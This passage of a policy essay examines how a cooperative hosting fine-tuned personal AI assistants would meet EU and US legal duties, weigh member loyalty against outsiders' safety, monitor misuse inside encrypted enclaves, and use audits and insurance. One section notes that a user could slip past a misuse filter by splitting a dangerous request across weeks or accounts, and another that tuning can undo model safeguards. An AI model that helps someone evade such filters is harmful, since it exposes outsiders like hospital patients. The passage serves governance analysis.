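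The Commission could still intervene, because since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). An order to withdraw the base model would bind the laboratory but would not delete the cooperative's local copy.

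### High-risk uses and the 2026 postponement

High-risk systems include those that employers use to choose between job applicants. Their providers will have to meet detailed requirements in areas such as accuracy and documentation. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. The cooperative has about a year to prepare.

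A cooperative overseeing a model's safety should start with its description of the service. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, if a provider presents an assistant as suitable for everything and excludes no high-risk uses, the assistant counts as intended for those uses too. If the cooperative excludes them and a member uses the assistant to rank job applicants anyway, she may become the provider herself.

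A cooperative that wants to offer a high-risk service should plan for emergencies. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, treats replacing the base model as a grey area and says the change might require a fresh assessment unless the provider had foreseen it in the first one. A cooperative that had described in its first assessment how it would change base models could install corrected weights sooner.

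Since August 2026, providers of new AI systems, including ordinary assistants, have had to design them so that people know when they are dealing with AI. Mayer Brown reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, an AI agent must also disclose whom it acts for. If the woman's assistant wrote to her sister on its own, it would have to say that it was an AI acting for the woman. A draft that the woman read and sent herself probably would not need this notice.

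The AI Act does not settle who compensates the hospital's patients. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026, let people claim for injury, damaged property or lost personal data without proving that anyone was careless. The rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a cooperative that builds such a model into a service its members pay for may count as the manufacturer. An injured patient would still have to show that a defect in the assistant caused the harm.

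### American state laws

The best-known state laws on AI safety would not cover the cooperative. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to developers that have themselves used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, including later tuning. Training the ten thousand adapters would take less than a thousandth of that. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also targets the largest developers.

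Laws about how a service treats people apply to smaller operators. Since January 2026, California has required anyone who offers a companion chatbot there to have a procedure for conversations about suicide, and an injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law probably wouldn't cover a cooperative whose members only used its tool to draft letters, but it could if a member spent her evenings talking to a model of her late husband. New York has a similar law.

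Tennessee's ELVIS Act makes people liable for offering tools whose main purpose is to reproduce someone's voice without permission. A singers' cooperative could break it by keeping a clone running after the singer withdrew her consent. Texas forbids offering AI with the intention of encouraging self-harm or crime, so its law would not cover a flaw that was merely overlooked. The hospital would have a better chance under ordinary negligence law, particularly if the operator had known about the flaw for weeks and done nothing.

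### Loyalty to members and harm to outsiders

The board that decides on the shutdown owes its loyalty to the members. Retraining may cost them $132,000 and leave them without their assistants for 18 days. The hospital and its patients gain most from the shutdown, but they have no vote. A trustee would be in the same position as the board. Neither may break the law for the members' sake, but if no law requires a shutdown, a loyal board might choose the filter and hope that it works.

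Companies have this conflict too, because their directors answer to shareholders, but a large company usually has more to lose from a scandal or a lawsuit. Members of a registered cooperative risk little beyond their shares, unlike token holders of an unregistered DAO. That makes the cooperative safe to join, but if it has no money, an injured patient may get nothing.

Garrido-Merchán applies Elinor Ostrom's principles for shared resources to AI. One principle is that monitors should answer to the people who use the resource. This works for a pasture, because herders who let it be overgrazed lose their own grass. It works less well for a shared AI model, because members could tolerate a dangerous model for years without being harmed themselves. Another of Ostrom's principles, that small bodies should sit within larger ones, is more useful. A federation of cooperatives, or a regulator, could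 represent the people whom no single cooperative serves.

A cooperative's founding document can remove much of the conflict between loyalty to members and the safety of other people. If it defines the cooperative's purpose as providing assistants that do not endanger others, a board that shuts down a dangerous one is carrying out the purpose members agreed to, so no member has grounds to accuse it of disloyalty. The document should also name who decides what counts as dangerous, or the board will be tempted to define danger narrowly.

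### Privacy against checks for misuse

A host that can read requests might catch a member who is trying to break into a hospital's network. The Inference Cooperative runs some of its models in encrypted enclaves. If a cooperative ran personal adapters this way, its engineers couldn't read a member's letters or what a friend had told her in confidence, but they also couldn't inspect requests for misuse.

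An automatic filter inside the enclave could refuse a plainly dangerous request without showing the text to anyone. It would be less likely to catch someone who split the request into harmless-looking questions and asked them over several weeks or from several accounts. If it refused a nurse's innocent question about hospital security, nobody could find out why unless she shared the question.

The cooperative could allow the filter to report only the number of refusals on each account. If 10,000 members each make 50 requests a day and the filter wrongly refuses one in 100,000, it will make about 150 mistakes a month. Reporting only accounts with at least five refusals in a month would exclude nearly all of these mistakes if they were random, but some members' work would trigger the filter repeatedly. A member who works in hospital security, for example, might reach five refusals every week.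 The operator could ask her for an explanation, or for a few of the conversations, before suspending her account.

Even a count reveals some information, so members should know about it before they join. The cooperative might also offer full secrecy only for models that could do limited damage and require some monitoring for the most capable ones. Members who object can run an open-weight model at home, where nobody monitors them.

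### The case for dispersed ownership

Keeping models with a few companies would not remove these problems. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that tuning can also undo safeguards in closed models if the company lets customers tune them, and that restricting the release of weights therefore does not address the underlying weakness. The paper is right about the weakness, but a company that keeps the weights can still inspect the training data and withdraw an unsafe model, which no one can do with a downloaded copy.

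The argument about power is harder to answer. Personal assistants read people's mail and write in their names. A company that hosted them for a hundred million people could alter them all overnight to favour its own products or a political candidate, or a government could order it to do so. Users might not notice, because each would see only a slight change in their own letters. To gain the same influence over ten thousand independent cooperatives, someone would have to capture their boards or engineers one at a time, and members who can inspect the files and dismiss the manager might catch some of these attempts. Honest mistakes would also spread less widely, unless the cooperatives all used the same base model.

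How much this helps depends on the kind of harm. Compare one company with 50 equally large cooperatives, and suppose every host has a 98% chance of fixing a flaw in time, independently of the others. On average, 2% of users remain exposed in both cases. With one company, there is a 2% chance that everybody is exposed at once. With 50 cooperatives, that is practically impossible, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of them still has the flaw. Dispersed ownership is therefore safer against harms that require control of most people's assistants, such as swaying an election, but more dangerous where a single unpatched copy is enough, as with the attack on the hospital.

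Unpatched copies of open-weight models will exist whatever cooperatives do, so a cooperative should often be compared with people running the same weights alone. These people have nobody to follow security notices or test adapters for them, and an outsider harmed by their model may be unable to find them. A cooperative can pay for engineers and tests that few of its members could afford, and regulators have an address where they can contact it. It improves safety if it mainly attracts people who would otherwise run the model alone. If most members switched from a company's service that was well monitored, it may reduce safety, at least until it builds comparable skills.

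### Fixed rules, outside auditors and insurance

The members could adopt safety rules that a later vote alone cannot remove. A simple version would require the operator to suspend any model that a named outside body declares seriously unsafe. The charter could stop a majority from deleting this rule by requiring that body's consent to any change. However, rules about AI go out of date quickly, and a ban written for today's models might block a harmless feature in three years. It is better to make the procedure permanent and leave the list of dangerous behaviours to people who can update it.

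Someone has to check whether the cooperative follows its fixed rules. The cooperative makes all ten thousand adapters in the same way, so an auditor can assess that process without auditing each adapter separately. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) proposes judging a training recipe by how often the models it produces fail, instead of judging a single finished model. For small recipes like those it studied, a full audit takes minutes to hours of computing, so the bigger obstacle is access, which a cooperative with its own weights can grant. The auditor's sample should include some members with unusual messages, because the recipe may work badly for them. The auditor should also be free to publish its findings, since a private report to the board would not help outsiders.

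The cooperative must also decide who is responsible for what. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the makers of the most powerful models separates four responsibilities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists them as risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This division suits a cooperative well, although the code is not meant for a body of its size. One volunteer should not hold all four responsibilities. The elected board could oversee risk, one engineer could own the decision to suspend a model, other staff could run the tests, and the outside auditor could provide assurance.

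Unlike the other designs, insurance can compensate the people who were hurt. If $10 million of cover cost 1% a year, each member would pay $10 annually. An insurer could also require audits and raise the price for a cooperative that ignored them, which would give members a financial reason to care about outsiders. But insurers have little experience of harm from personal models, so they may charge much more or exclude deliberate misuse like that at the hospital. A policy with that exclusion would pay if an assistant leaked a friend's secret by mistake, but it would not compensate the hospital's patients. The cooperative should therefore check the exclusions before comparing prices.
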